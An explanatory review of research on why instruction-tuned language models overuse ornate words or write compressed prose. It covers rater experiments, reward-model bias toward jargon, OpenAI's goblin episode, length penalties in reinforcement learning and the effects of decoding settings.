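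Studies with matched openings are a better test of the genre explanation. Juzek and Ward had a base model and its tuned version continue the same biomedical abstracts under the same instruction, and the tuned version used "underscore" 29 times as often. Anand and colleagues also used matched openings, in five genres, and found a difference in each. Genre can explain why chatbots' answers differ from text in general, but not why a base model and its tuned version continue the same passage differently.

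A narrower version of Mahapatra's argument still holds. In the *New Yorker* experiment, adding an instruction made the base model's style much more uniform without any tuning. Some of the apparent effect of tuning may therefore come from the instructions that tuned models receive, particularly in studies that give base and tuned models different prompts.

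## Do human raters and reward models prefer ornate wording?

Human raters have at most a slight preference for the words that chat models overuse. Reward models, which stand in for raters during training, favor needless jargon much more clearly. Preference training can greatly amplify even a slight preference among raters.

### Two experiments with human raters

Juzek and Ward ran the first experiment in 2024. They had ChatGPT-3.5 write biomedical abstracts in two versions, one with at least three of the 21 words they had identified as overused and one with none. They then asked 201 people in India which version they preferred.

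After exclusions, the researchers had 607 ratings of 30 pairs. Raters chose the version without the overused words slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174). In the half of the pairs where one version had "delve" in its first sentence, raters rejected that version about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the other pairs, they chose the version with the overused words about 52% of the time, which is not significantly different from half.

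Juzek and Ward suspect that some raters already associated "delve" with chatbots. They also think it was a mistake to force ChatGPT to use particular words, since this can spoil a text. In one version, for example, the findings of a study on blood pressure "surpass previous knowledge". The experiment also collected only 607 ratings, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points, so it could easily have missed a preference of two or three points.

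In the second experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, the tuned version of Llama 3.2 chose its own words, writing 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords. The researchers discarded versions shorter than 90 words or longer than 110, and any that contained one of the 21 words, because raters might recognize those words. That left 8,710 versions.

Each version then received a score. The researchers had already measured how much more often tuned Llama uses each word than base Llama does, and they turned these increases into points:

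word score = percentage increase / 1,000

version score = sum of the scores of all its words

Each use of "underscore", which rose by 2,829%, adds 2.8 points to a version's score, while each use of "of", which rose by 2%, adds only 0.002. The researchers paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract, then kept the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps and similar lengths. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

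The score depends heavily on a few unstable percentages, such as the one for "nuanced". A single use of that word adds 8.3 points, more than the average total for a high-scoring version. Juzek and Ward chose extreme pairs because random pairs would have required far more ratings, but this choice also makes a preference easier to detect than it would be between two ordinary answers.

The study recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. It excluded 187 of them (46.8%): 158 for failing a check that told them to click a particular button, 18 for answering too fast, and 11 for rating too few pairs. The remaining 213 people gave 4,039 ratings.

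Excluding careless participants removes random clicks, which would otherwise pull the result toward 50%. But it may also make the sample less like professional raters. Juzek and Ward suspect that hurried raters use certain words as a shortcut for judging quality, and the exclusions removed many of the most hurried participants.

Raters chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time. This preference is highly significant in a chi-square test (χ² = 9.4, p < 0.01), but the test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person gave about 19 of them and each pair received about 135. Ratings of the same pair are not independent, because most raters will reject a badly written version whatever its score.

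A mixed model can allow for such differences between people and between pairs. Juzek and Ward's model gave the same average, 0.524, with a z-value of 33.2. That z-value compares the average with zero, as though raters might never choose the high-scoring version. The relevant comparison is with 0.5, and the published figures are enough to calculate it:

standard error = 0.524 / 33.2 = 0.0158

z = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 = 1.5

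This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.3% to 55.5%, so the experiment suggests a slight preference but doesn't establish one. The preference also varied between pairs, with an estimated standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, three times the average preference.

Some of that variation may come from "nuanced". In pairs where the high-scoring version contained the word, that version won only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, so it needs a separate test. If it holds, it is a problem for their explanation, because "nuanced" had the largest increase of any word in tuned Llama. Their explanation could still be right if raters turned against the word only after chatbots had made it conspicuous, and Meta's raters judged their answers before then.

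### Did "delve" come from African English?

A popular explanation for why models overuse "delve" is that raters in Africa use the word more than people elsewhere do. Juzek and Ward cite a 2024 Guardian article by Alex Hern, who points to Nigerian English in particular. If a word sounds natural to raters, they may choose answers that contain it, and a model trained on their choices would use it more.

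Juzek and Ward looked up their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different national varieties. They found no variety in which the words were especially common.

This is only weak evidence against the claim, because most of the collections contain about a million words. "Delves" occurs between 0.3 and 3.2 times per million words in the larger bodies of human text that the researchers checked, so they could expect at most a few occurrences in each national collection. One variety could use the word two or three times as often as the others without the difference showing. But the collections are large enough to make it very unlikely that any variety uses "delves" at anything like ChatGPT's rate of 183 per million.

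The rating experiments can't settle the question either. The first had raters only from India. The second had mostly African raters, but its texts didn't include "delve". A direct test would show the same pairs of texts to raters in Nigeria and in another country, such as Britain.

Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations. Raters may share the taste of their generation, since they tend to be young (the average age in the second experiment was 30) and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared. Alternatively, the task may be responsible, if people who skim unfamiliar text take an impressive word as a sign of quality. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other.

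### How a small preference can grow

Preference training rewards answers that graders like, but it also pulls the model back toward its starting point. The strength of that pull is usually written β. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use a standard result for the best possible balance between the two:

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

P_old(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the formula for answer A by the one for answer B gives the odds between them:

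P_new(A) / P_new(B) = [P_old(A) / P_old(B)] × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

The usual formula for reward models links rewards to choices. If graders pick A over B with probability p, then e^(r_A − r_B) = p / (1 − p). Substituting this gives:

new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

When the pull toward the starting model is weak, β is small, so the exponent 1/β is large. The table shows the multiplier for several values of p, including those from the second rater experiment.

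| How often graders pick A | Multiplier at β = 0.1 | Multiplier at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.6% (pairs with "nuanced") | 0.26 | 0.001 |
| 51% | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 52.4% (all pairs) | 2.6 | about 120 |
| 54.5% (pairs without "nuanced") | 6.1 | about 8,300 |

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either version of an abstract. If p = 0.524, the trained model would write the version with more of the suspect words 72% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.02.

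This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. It assumes that the reward model learns the graders' preference exactly and that training reaches the ideal balance, but real training stops after a limited number of steps. The formula also applies to whole texts rather than single words, and the two versions of an abstract differ in several words. If five words contributed equally to the preference, each would multiply the odds by about 1.2 at β = 0.1 and 2.6 at β = 0.02.

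The calculation is also very sensitive to p. At β = 0.02, the confidence interval from the rater experiment gives multipliers from 0.25 to more than 60,000. Tuned Llama used "underscore" 29 times as often as the base model. A preference too slight for any rater to notice could produce that increase, but the formula is compatible with almost any other figure too.

### Reward models and jargon

Lambert warns that subtle biases in preference data easily pass to the final model, and that developers wouldn't think to mention many of them in their instructions to raters.

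In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on five superficial features, including jargon, which they define as unnecessary specialized terms. For each of 100 questions that people had asked chatbots, a language model rewrote an answer to add jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting were less likely to favor one of them.

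One plain answer in the paper reads "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight". The ornate version, which uses jargon, begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models. On average, the models' scores conflicted with the majority's choice on more than half of the jargon pairs, so they predicted people's preferences no better than a coin toss. Most of the errors favored jargon, since the models scored the jargon version higher much more often than people chose it. For pairs that differed in their use of lists, the conflict rate was only about 15%.

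The data used to train all four reward models is part of the explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from it. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The researchers treat these preferences as human choices, but *Verbalized Sampling* lists the dataset's labels as coming from a mixture of sources, so models may have made some of them.

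The people who judged the rewritten pairs were less favorable to jargon than the training data suggests. Answers with jargon may therefore have won in the training data for other reasons, such as being more detailed or accurate, and the reward models may have learned to reward the technical terms rather than those qualities. If so, telling raters to ignore impressive vocabulary would do little good, because they weren't choosing answers for their vocabulary.

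To test whether the training data was responsible, Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer contained extra jargon. After retraining, the reward models' rankings differed from people's 17.1 percentage points less often on jargon, and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. This is good evidence that the bias depends on the training pairs. The researchers didn't train a chat model with these reward models, so they didn't measure the effect on a chatbot's wording.

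Developers also use chat models as judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges and found that their judgments differed from people's most on length and vagueness, and less on jargon. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may have different biases.

### OpenAI's goblins

Outside researchers can't usually see the rewards that companies use. The clearest case of a reward changing a model's vocabulary therefore comes from a developer's own investigation, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026).

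After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures, often as metaphors. A safety researcher asked the company to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in an investigation of the chatbot's verbal habits, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175%.

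OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose. It produced 2.5% of the responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response had, on average, about 80 times as many mentions as other responses. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* explains that one reward signal in training gave higher scores to answers with creature words than to otherwise similar answers without them.

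The habit then spread to responses where nobody had asked for the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's explanation is that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse the model's answers as fine-tuning examples or preference data. A narrow reward can affect a model's general style, much as one model's phrasing can pass to another through example answers.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used these words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. In its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI used the system prompt to tell GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins unless they were clearly relevant.

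A goblin metaphor in an answer about software is ornate phrasing, since a plain statement would do. The goblin case is stronger evidence about cause than the rater experiments because OpenAI could examine the reward itself. But that reward was for a deliberately playful personality, and "delve" and "tapestry" may have a different origin. No developer has published a comparable explanation of where those words came from.

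### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang and colleagues propose that raters favor text that is familiar and predictable, which is nearly the opposite of a taste for rare words. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure, and judge statements that are easy to read as more truthful. They express the idea as a formula:

reward = true quality + α × log-probability of the answer under a base model

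A base model gives a high probability to text that resembles what people usually write, so a positive α means that raters reward typical text for its own sake. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct, by checking which answer in each pair the raters had found more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

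In four other tests with widely used preference datasets, including a newer version of the same one, base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time. Some of those preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

If raters do reward typical text, preference training exaggerates whatever the base model already tends to write. Among answers of equal quality, *Verbalized Sampling* derives this result:

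P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ would be 6.7, a drastic change. But the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For 200-token answers, the conversion would divide α by 200, so γ would be only about 1.03. The evidence that raters favor typical text is good, but it doesn't show that this preference alone has a large effect on a model.

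The hypothesis also does not easily explain rare ornate words. Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 shifts probability toward answers that were already likely. Suppose a base model would write "show" with probability 0.40 and "highlight" with probability 0.35. Raising these probabilities to the power γ = 2 would increase the odds in favor of "show" from 1.14 to 1.31. A preference for familiar text would therefore favor the plain word wherever the base model already does, and base Llama rarely wrote "underscore".

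Stock phrases fit the hypothesis better. After "plays a", the words "crucial role" are highly predictable, and a rater may find them reassuring. The hypothesis could also help explain why tuned models write more uniformly than base models, although *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can make output more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. The hypothesis doesn't explain the hard-to-read constructions that Clark and colleagues found in recent models, which may result from rewards for correct answers.

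### What readers think of elaborate prose

Oppenheimer's experiments suggest that using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent usually backfires. Of the 110 Stanford undergraduates he surveyed, 86.4% said they had done this. The table gives students' average ratings of the plainer and more elaborate versions of each text.

| Text | What students rated | Plainer version | More elaborate version |
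|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate school applications | Whether to admit the applicant (−7 to 7) | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Descartes, with his name | Author's intelligence (1 to 7) | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, without his name | Author's intelligence (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Dissertation abstract | Author's intelligence (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.3 |

Oppenheimer argues that long words make a text harder to read, and that readers think less of the author as a result. In the application experiment, the effect of the long words shrank considerably after he controlled for how hard each student had found the text.

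The samples were small (71, 39 and 85 students). Oppenheimer reports a significant effect of wording in all three experiments, but the test values for the applications and for Descartes correspond to p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06 by the usual calculation. All three effects were in the same direction, which is more convincing than any single result.

The most elaborate applications were also far more ornate than a typical chatbot answer. When Oppenheimer replaced only every third eligible word with a longer one, the average rating was −0.17, which wasn't reliably different from the original's. A few ornate words in an otherwise clear answer may therefore do the author little harm.

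In a test closer to everyday chatbot use, Miletić and Falk asked 20 language-technology researchers to compare 200 passages from papers in their field with versions that GPT-3.5 had edited to improve them. Two researchers rated each pair on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means no preference. They favored the edited versions by 0.44 points for clarity, 0.25 for excitement and 0.12 for authenticity. The 0.08-point difference for trustworthiness narrowly missed statistical significance.

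These edits made the vocabulary more elaborate, often replacing "use" with "utilize", yet readers found the result clearer. The prompts had asked for better grammar, coherence or readability, and those improvements could easily have outweighed a few longer words, so the finding doesn't mean that readers liked "utilize". A chatbot's answers can win comparisons in the same way, and preference training would then reinforce the ornate words along with the qualities readers wanted.

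Readers' stated opinions may also be a poor guide to their choices. The five researchers Miletić and Falk interviewed afterwards were generally negative about machine-written prose, although the ratings as a whole had favored it. Most had tried to guess which passages a model had edited but weren't confident in their guesses.

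## Does training for correct answers change the wording?

Training for correct answers probably changes a model's wording, but it seems to make the prose compressed rather than ornate. Recent models overuse several constructions that slow readers down. A small experiment produced one part of this style by rewarding answers that were correct and short. No published experiment has tested the cause in a large commercial model.

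Compressed prose leaves out words that the reader needs, while ornate prose adds words that the reader doesn't need. These invented sentences about the library show the difference:

| Style | Sentence | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The library could not open again until workers had replaced the roof. | 12 |
| Ornate | The reopening of the library's doors necessarily awaited the meticulous replacement of its roof. | 14 |
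| Compressed | Library reopen was roof-gated. | 4 |

A reader can work out the plain sentence from the ornate one alone, but not from the compressed one, which omits what the library was waiting for. It could have been a new roof, an inspection or a builder's invoice.

"Gated" is typical of a style that users have nicknamed "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes the style as technical vocabulary, such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", packed into very short statements about complicated relationships. Many of the terms have exact meanings in their original fields, but few readers know all of those fields.

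### Constructions that slow readers down

In October 2026, Clark and colleagues published the most detailed study of this style so far. They counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or harder reading. For five of these constructions, the table gives an example from the models' answers and a fuller wording.

| Construction | Example | Fuller wording |
|---|---|---|
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
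| Inanimate subject with a verb for people or animals | "the time objection misunderstands how service actually functions" | people who object to the time misunderstand how service works |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that generates soundtracks for horror movies |
| Relative clause without "that" | "the cell phone policy you are considering" | the cell phone policy that you are considering |
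| Word pair absent from a large sample of human text | "verified red against the original" | confirmed to fail on the original code |

They also measured how predictable each word was from the two words before it, and how far apart grammatically related words were. In one of Claude Sonnet 5's sentences, eight words separate "the guitar" from its verb, "teaches", so the reader has to keep the guitar in mind until reaching the verb.

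Most of these constructions are harmless in small numbers. People often leave out "that", and the cell phone example is clear. The study didn't ask anyone to read the models' answers, so its evidence that they are hard to understand comes from earlier experiments on the same constructions.

### Fourteen models and their paraphrases

Clark and colleagues tested nine large recent models: four versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. They added five small ones, namely the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and the base, instruct and reasoning versions of OLMo 3 7B. The models wrote in three settings:

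- In chat, 12 models each held ten conversations of up to 12 replies, with another Claude model playing the user. The human baseline was film and television subtitles.
- In coding, the nine large models each looked for bugs in five public software projects and discussed the fixes. The baseline was StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.
- In essays, all 14 models wrote ten answers to each of seven school assignments. The baseline was 2,934 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 that had received one of the top two scores.

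A human baseline can't fully separate wording from content, because an answer about a software bug may need word pairs that are rare elsewhere, whoever writes it. Paraphrasing the model's text by translating it into Japanese and back helps separate the two. For example, "This bites on Windows" might become "This causes problems on Windows". If a construction becomes less frequent after translation, the model could have used other wording.

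Machine translation favors common wording, so a round trip would probably remove some unusual phrasing even from a sentence written by a person. But it changed the text of the small models (the Llama models and the base OLMo model) very little on most measures, so translation alone doesn't explain the large changes in other models' text. This is only a partial check, and it is weaker for the base models because they wrote only essays, which changed less for all models.

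### What the models overused

In all three settings, almost all the large models used more rare word pairs than their paraphrases did. Most also used more nouns as verbs, more inanimate subjects with animate verbs and more relative clauses without "that". They used fewer relative clauses with "that", so they seem to have skipped an optional word rather than written more relative clauses overall. This result depends partly on the translation program, which may tend to include "that".

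All nine large models used rare word pairs, and animate verbs with inanimate subjects, more often than the human writers did. This comparison covers only essays, because the researchers had no human figures for these measures in chat or coding. Educated adults might also score higher than the high school students on both measures. But the Llama models and two of the OLMo models came much closer to the students on the same assignments, so the excess isn't common to all language models.

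Within the OLMo family, the difference from the paraphrases grew from the base model to the instruct model and again to the reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering. The reasoning model's differences were as large as those of the biggest commercial models. All three versions have seven billion parameters, so size can't explain the increase.

This pattern fits the idea that training for correct answers compresses prose, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that training. OLMo's developers also used supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and a software problem meant that the reasoning and instruct models ran with different system prompts. Li and colleagues examined each training stage separately in a larger OLMo model. They found that its fiction moved away from human style during fine-tuning and DPO, but no further during training with verifiable rewards. However,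 they used a general measure of style, and stories may need little of the technical explanation in which compression is most obvious.

The effects were smaller in essays than in chat or coding. Stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models, and the distance between related words stayed the same or grew slightly after translation. Clark and colleagues suggest that compression builds up over a long exchange, whereas each essay answered a single prompt. School essays also have a familiar form that the models may have followed. Comparing the first and last replies within each conversation would help separate these explanations.

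Newer models don't always write more compressed prose. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons across seven measures and three settings. The 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap in eight of them. Each model held only ten chats and five coding sessions, so the individual comparisons are imprecise, but their direction is consistent. Graphite also found that Opus 5.5's word use was closer to human writing than its predecessor's.

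### Training with a penalty for length

A model trained to solve problems works within a limited number of tokens. Clark and colleagues propose that this limit favors short wording, and that a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep that wording readable. They tested part of the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model.

The model received a structured description of an event and had to express it in one sentence. Given the event "mail", the agent "he", the recipient "the kids" and the theme "a book", it could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". A program accepted either sentence if it contained every phrase in its proper role. The reward was:

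reward = correctness × format − λ × number of tokens

Correctness and format are each 1 or 0, and λ is the penalty per token. With λ = 0.03, the shorter sentence about the book earns 0.03 more than the longer one. The researchers tried no penalty and penalties of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. They trained the model with and without a pull toward its original probabilities, and ran each combination three times, for 24 runs in all.

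The training items included three choices between a shorter and a longer wording, plus a control choice between two wordings of the same length. The researchers then tested six choices that were not in the training items.

| Shorter wording | Longer wording | In training? |
|---|---|---|
| gave his wife a gift | gave a gift to his wife | yes |
| the book the professor wrote | the book that the professor wrote | yes |
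| knew the answer was wrong | knew that the answer was wrong | yes |
| was sure the door was locked | was sure that the door was locked | no |
| so we could follow along | so that we could follow along | no |
| the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | no |
| a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | no |
| left early to catch the train | left early in order to catch the train | no |
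| ate all the cookies | ate all of the cookies | no |

Without the pull toward the original model, even the smallest penalty made the model omit "that" more than 98% of the time in the two trained constructions where it was optional. People vary more with the context and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which gives the reader some help.

With the pull, the preference grew more gradually. The same mathematics that applies to preference training gives the ideal result:

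new odds of the shorter wording = old odds × e^(λΔ/β)

Δ is the number of tokens saved and β is the strength of the pull, which was 0.04. If the original model chose each wording half the time, saving one token would raise the shorter wording's share to 56% at λ = 0.01, 68% at λ = 0.03 and 92% at λ = 0.1.

The model's tendency to drop "that" spread to the two untrained constructions where "that" is optional, but little further. Of the other four constructions, only "the old house's roof" became more likely as the penalty rose, and only without the pull. The model already strongly preferred "all the cookies", so that choice could change little. The choices involving the passive and "in order to" could have changed more but didn't.

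In the runs with neither a length penalty nor a pull, which most directly test training for correct answers alone, the share of shorter wordings ended anywhere from 0% to 100%. The reward favored neither wording, so small chance differences early in training may have grown until one wording took over. In the runs with a length penalty, the penalty set the direction of the change. Rewarding correctness alone can therefore change a model's wording a lot without pushing it in any particular direction.

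Clark and colleagues set out to show that a length penalty can change grammar, and this is good evidence that it can, but it is far from explaining Claudish. The model was tiny by current standards and wrote single sentences. All the shorter wordings in the table are ordinary English. The researchers didn't test whether a penalty leads to stacked nouns, new verbs or strange metaphors, and they couldn't observe the training of the commercial models.

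Earlier work found that training on human feedback rewards longer answers, which is a reason to suspect verifiable rewards more than preference training. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) supports the broader point that a reward for correctness can fail to cover the other qualities of an answer. Adding a second reward for resembling human answers kept the gains in accuracy and improved qualities that the correctness reward had left out or harmed.

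### An explanation from Anthropic

According to *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Jackson Kernion, an engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, blames two parts of its training for the decline in its writing. After Opus 4.6, Anthropic concentrated more on mathematics and code. It also trained the models extensively to write technical explanations for other AI models, which Kernion considers the main cause of Claudish. Models can keep track of far more information at once than people can, so text that suits them may be too dense for human readers.

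Kernion's explanation differs from the one Clark and colleagues tested. A model writing for other models could produce dense prose even without a penalty for length, if those models don't need the missing words. Unlike outside researchers, Kernion has seen how Anthropic trains Claude, but the report includes no measurements. He said that more training in mathematics and code requires more reward for clear explanations, and that Opus 5.5 strikes a better balance. Opus 5.5 had come out the day before, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), so he was also speaking about his employer's new product.

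### Metaphors that are both ornate and compressed

Some metaphors are showy and also leave out what the reader needs. *why does claude seem to make abstract things into actors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pairs sentences by Claude Fable 5 with literal translations. It translates "The run day speaks first" as "running a particular task takes priority over other tasks or topics". The original sentence is ornate because it describes a day as speaking, and compressed because it mentions neither priority nor the competing tasks.

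The post argues that such metaphors are compact because the literal versions are much longer. This is true of some examples, but others have a short plain equivalent. "Tasks wearing a question's clothes" has five words, while "tasks phrased as questions" has four and is clearer, so that metaphor is ornate rather than compact. A count of inanimate subjects with animate verbs, like the one in Clark and colleagues' study, would include both compact and ornate metaphors, so a high count doesn't by itself show that a model compresses its prose.

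### Complaints about models in 2026

Users complain about both ornate phrasing and compression, and sometimes about excessive length. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collected posts from Reddit in August. One user complained that a model spends half or more of an answer "writing poetry", which sounds like ornate phrasing, although the user also objected that most of the points were irrelevant. Another found the newest Claude models so cryptic that they had to look up words and phrases, which fits compression better. A third called Opus 5 "overly verbose" and hard to read. These are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post, so they don't show how common each fault is.

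An answer can be both too long and too compressed if it makes too many points and explains each in too few words. A request for brevity might remove some points but leave the remaining sentences just as cryptic. The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, reported on August 20 that developers couldn't read what Opus 5 wrote, and that Anthropic had released a "Concise" output style the same day. Such a setting addresses the length of an answer more directly than it addresses cryptic sentences.

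Opus 5.5 writes longer answers than Opus 5, but in shorter sentences. On Arena, a site where users compare models, the average answer grew from 453 words to 481, while the average sentence shrank from 12.14 words to 10.03 (杨, 2026, *AI 写作特征减少*). An average answer therefore has about 48 sentences instead of 37. Opus 5.5 may state connections that Opus 5 left to the reader, or it may just make more points.

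## Do temperature, other decoding settings and prompts matter?

Temperature seems to have little effect on a chat model's overall style. Its effect on individual overused words could be larger, but nobody appears to have published a direct test. Prompts have a clearer effect. A long system prompt gave GPT-3.5 a markedly different style, and even the markers that separate chat turns make a model's answers less varied.

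### How temperature changes word choice

At every step, the program that picks the next token can first rescale the model's probabilities, using a temperature T:

new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

Suppose that after "The results" a model gives "show" a probability of 0.5, "highlight" 0.3 and "underscore" 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the formula squares the probabilities to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the second row of this table:

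| Temperature | show | highlight | underscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The formula doesn't work at a temperature of exactly 0, so at that setting programs always pick the most likely token. OpenAI's temperature setting runs from 0 to 2, according to *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026).

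A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. If a program samples at this temperature without excluding any tokens and the text still contains too many ornate words, the cause must be in the model or the prompt.

A lower temperature favors whichever word is already the likeliest, which may be the plain one. Imagine a text with 100 places where any of the three verbs would fit. "Underscore" has a probability of 0.5 in the places where it is the model's favorite and 0.2 in the rest. The table gives the expected number of uses for two such models:

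| Temperature | "Underscore" is the favorite in 20 places | "Underscore" is the favorite in 60 places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 44 |
| 1 | 26 | 38 |
| 2 | 29 | 35 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 would cut the first model's use of the word by about a quarter and raise the second's by more than half. The increase can be much larger where many words would fit. If a model's most likely adjective has a probability of only 5%, with the rest spread over dozens of others, a temperature of 0 makes that adjective 20 times as likely.

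The formula therefore can't predict whether a lower temperature makes text more ornate, because that depends on which words the model ranks first. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) examined word associations, in which a model responds to a cue word. The most likely responses from Llama, Mistral and Qwen models tended to be the ones most typical of people, so a lower temperature should make such responses more ordinary. But in Parikh's census, nearly half the answers to "pick a word" were "serendipity", and a lower temperature would probably make that answer more common.

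### Settings that exclude or penalize tokens

A program can also exclude unlikely tokens before it samples. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the first two of these methods:

- Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the likeliest token's.

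A top-k of 2, a top-p of 0.8 and a min-p of 0.5 each remove "underscore" from the three verbs, leaving "show" with a probability of 0.625 and "highlight" with 0.375.

Excluding tokens is unlikely to cause large overuse ratios by itself. With a top-p of 0.9, the remaining tokens hold at least 90% of the probability, so excluding the rest multiplies each remaining token's probability by at most about 1.11 at any step.

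Penalties on repeated words are a more plausible cause of ornate phrasing. Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Words*, describe two that OpenAI offers. A presence penalty applies in full once a token has appeared in the text, while a frequency penalty grows each time the token appears. The program subtracts the penalty from the token's raw score, so a penalty of 1 divides its odds against any other token by e, about 2.7. This is how the probabilities would change once a text has used "show":

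| Setting | show | highlight | underscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Presence penalty of 1, after one use | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Frequency penalty of 0.5, after four uses | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Penalties on repeated words fall mostly on plain words, which recur more often than their elaborate synonyms. A text about a library has to mention the library repeatedly, and a strong penalty could push the model toward "the venerable edifice". The penalty would also discourage a second "tapestry", but not the first, because it counts only the words in the current text.

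Paech and colleagues point out the same limitation in DRY, a setting that prevents a text from repeating its own word sequences. DRY can't detect a phrase that a model uses once in each of a thousand answers, so they built a sampler that works from a list of phrases. Another setting, XTC, removes the most likely tokens when several exceed a set probability. Among the three verbs, it could remove "show" and leave the two more elaborate ones.

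Martínez and colleagues tested temperature, top-p, and the presence and frequency penalties, but they measured lexical diversity rather than ornateness. They gave GPT-3.5 about 500 essay topics and questions, and gave GPT-4 the 175 topics that came from *The New York Times*. Lexical diversity rose roughly in proportion to the presence penalty. It rose only slightly with temperature, and top-p made almost no difference except near its maximum of 1. Temperatures of 1.4 or more and frequency penalties of 1 or more produced too many non-words to be useful (one passage includes "itisdiretenely crucial renember").

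The presence penalty made these models vary their words more, as the calculation suggests. Counting how often each word appears in pairs such as "use" and "utilize", in answers written with and without the penalty, would show whether the new words were more elaborate. Martínez and colleagues have published their texts, so other researchers could do this without generating new ones.

### English and Czech texts at two temperatures

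The broadest test of temperature's effect on style is in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, by three linguists at Charles University in Prague. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) describe how they made the texts for it in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*. They gave models the first 500 words of each of 500 English and 676 Czech texts in many genres. The tuned models also received a short system prompt asking them to continue in the same manner and style.

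The study covers 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, all from 2025 or earlier. Most generated text at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. The linguists compared the continuations with what the human authors had written next, using Biber's six dimensions for English and eight dimensions designed for Czech.

In one example, a memoir's author writes simply about learning what hope means. GPT-4.5 continued the passage by describing real hope as "brave, grounding, life-giving". The base version of Llama 3.1 continued it in a style much closer to the author's.

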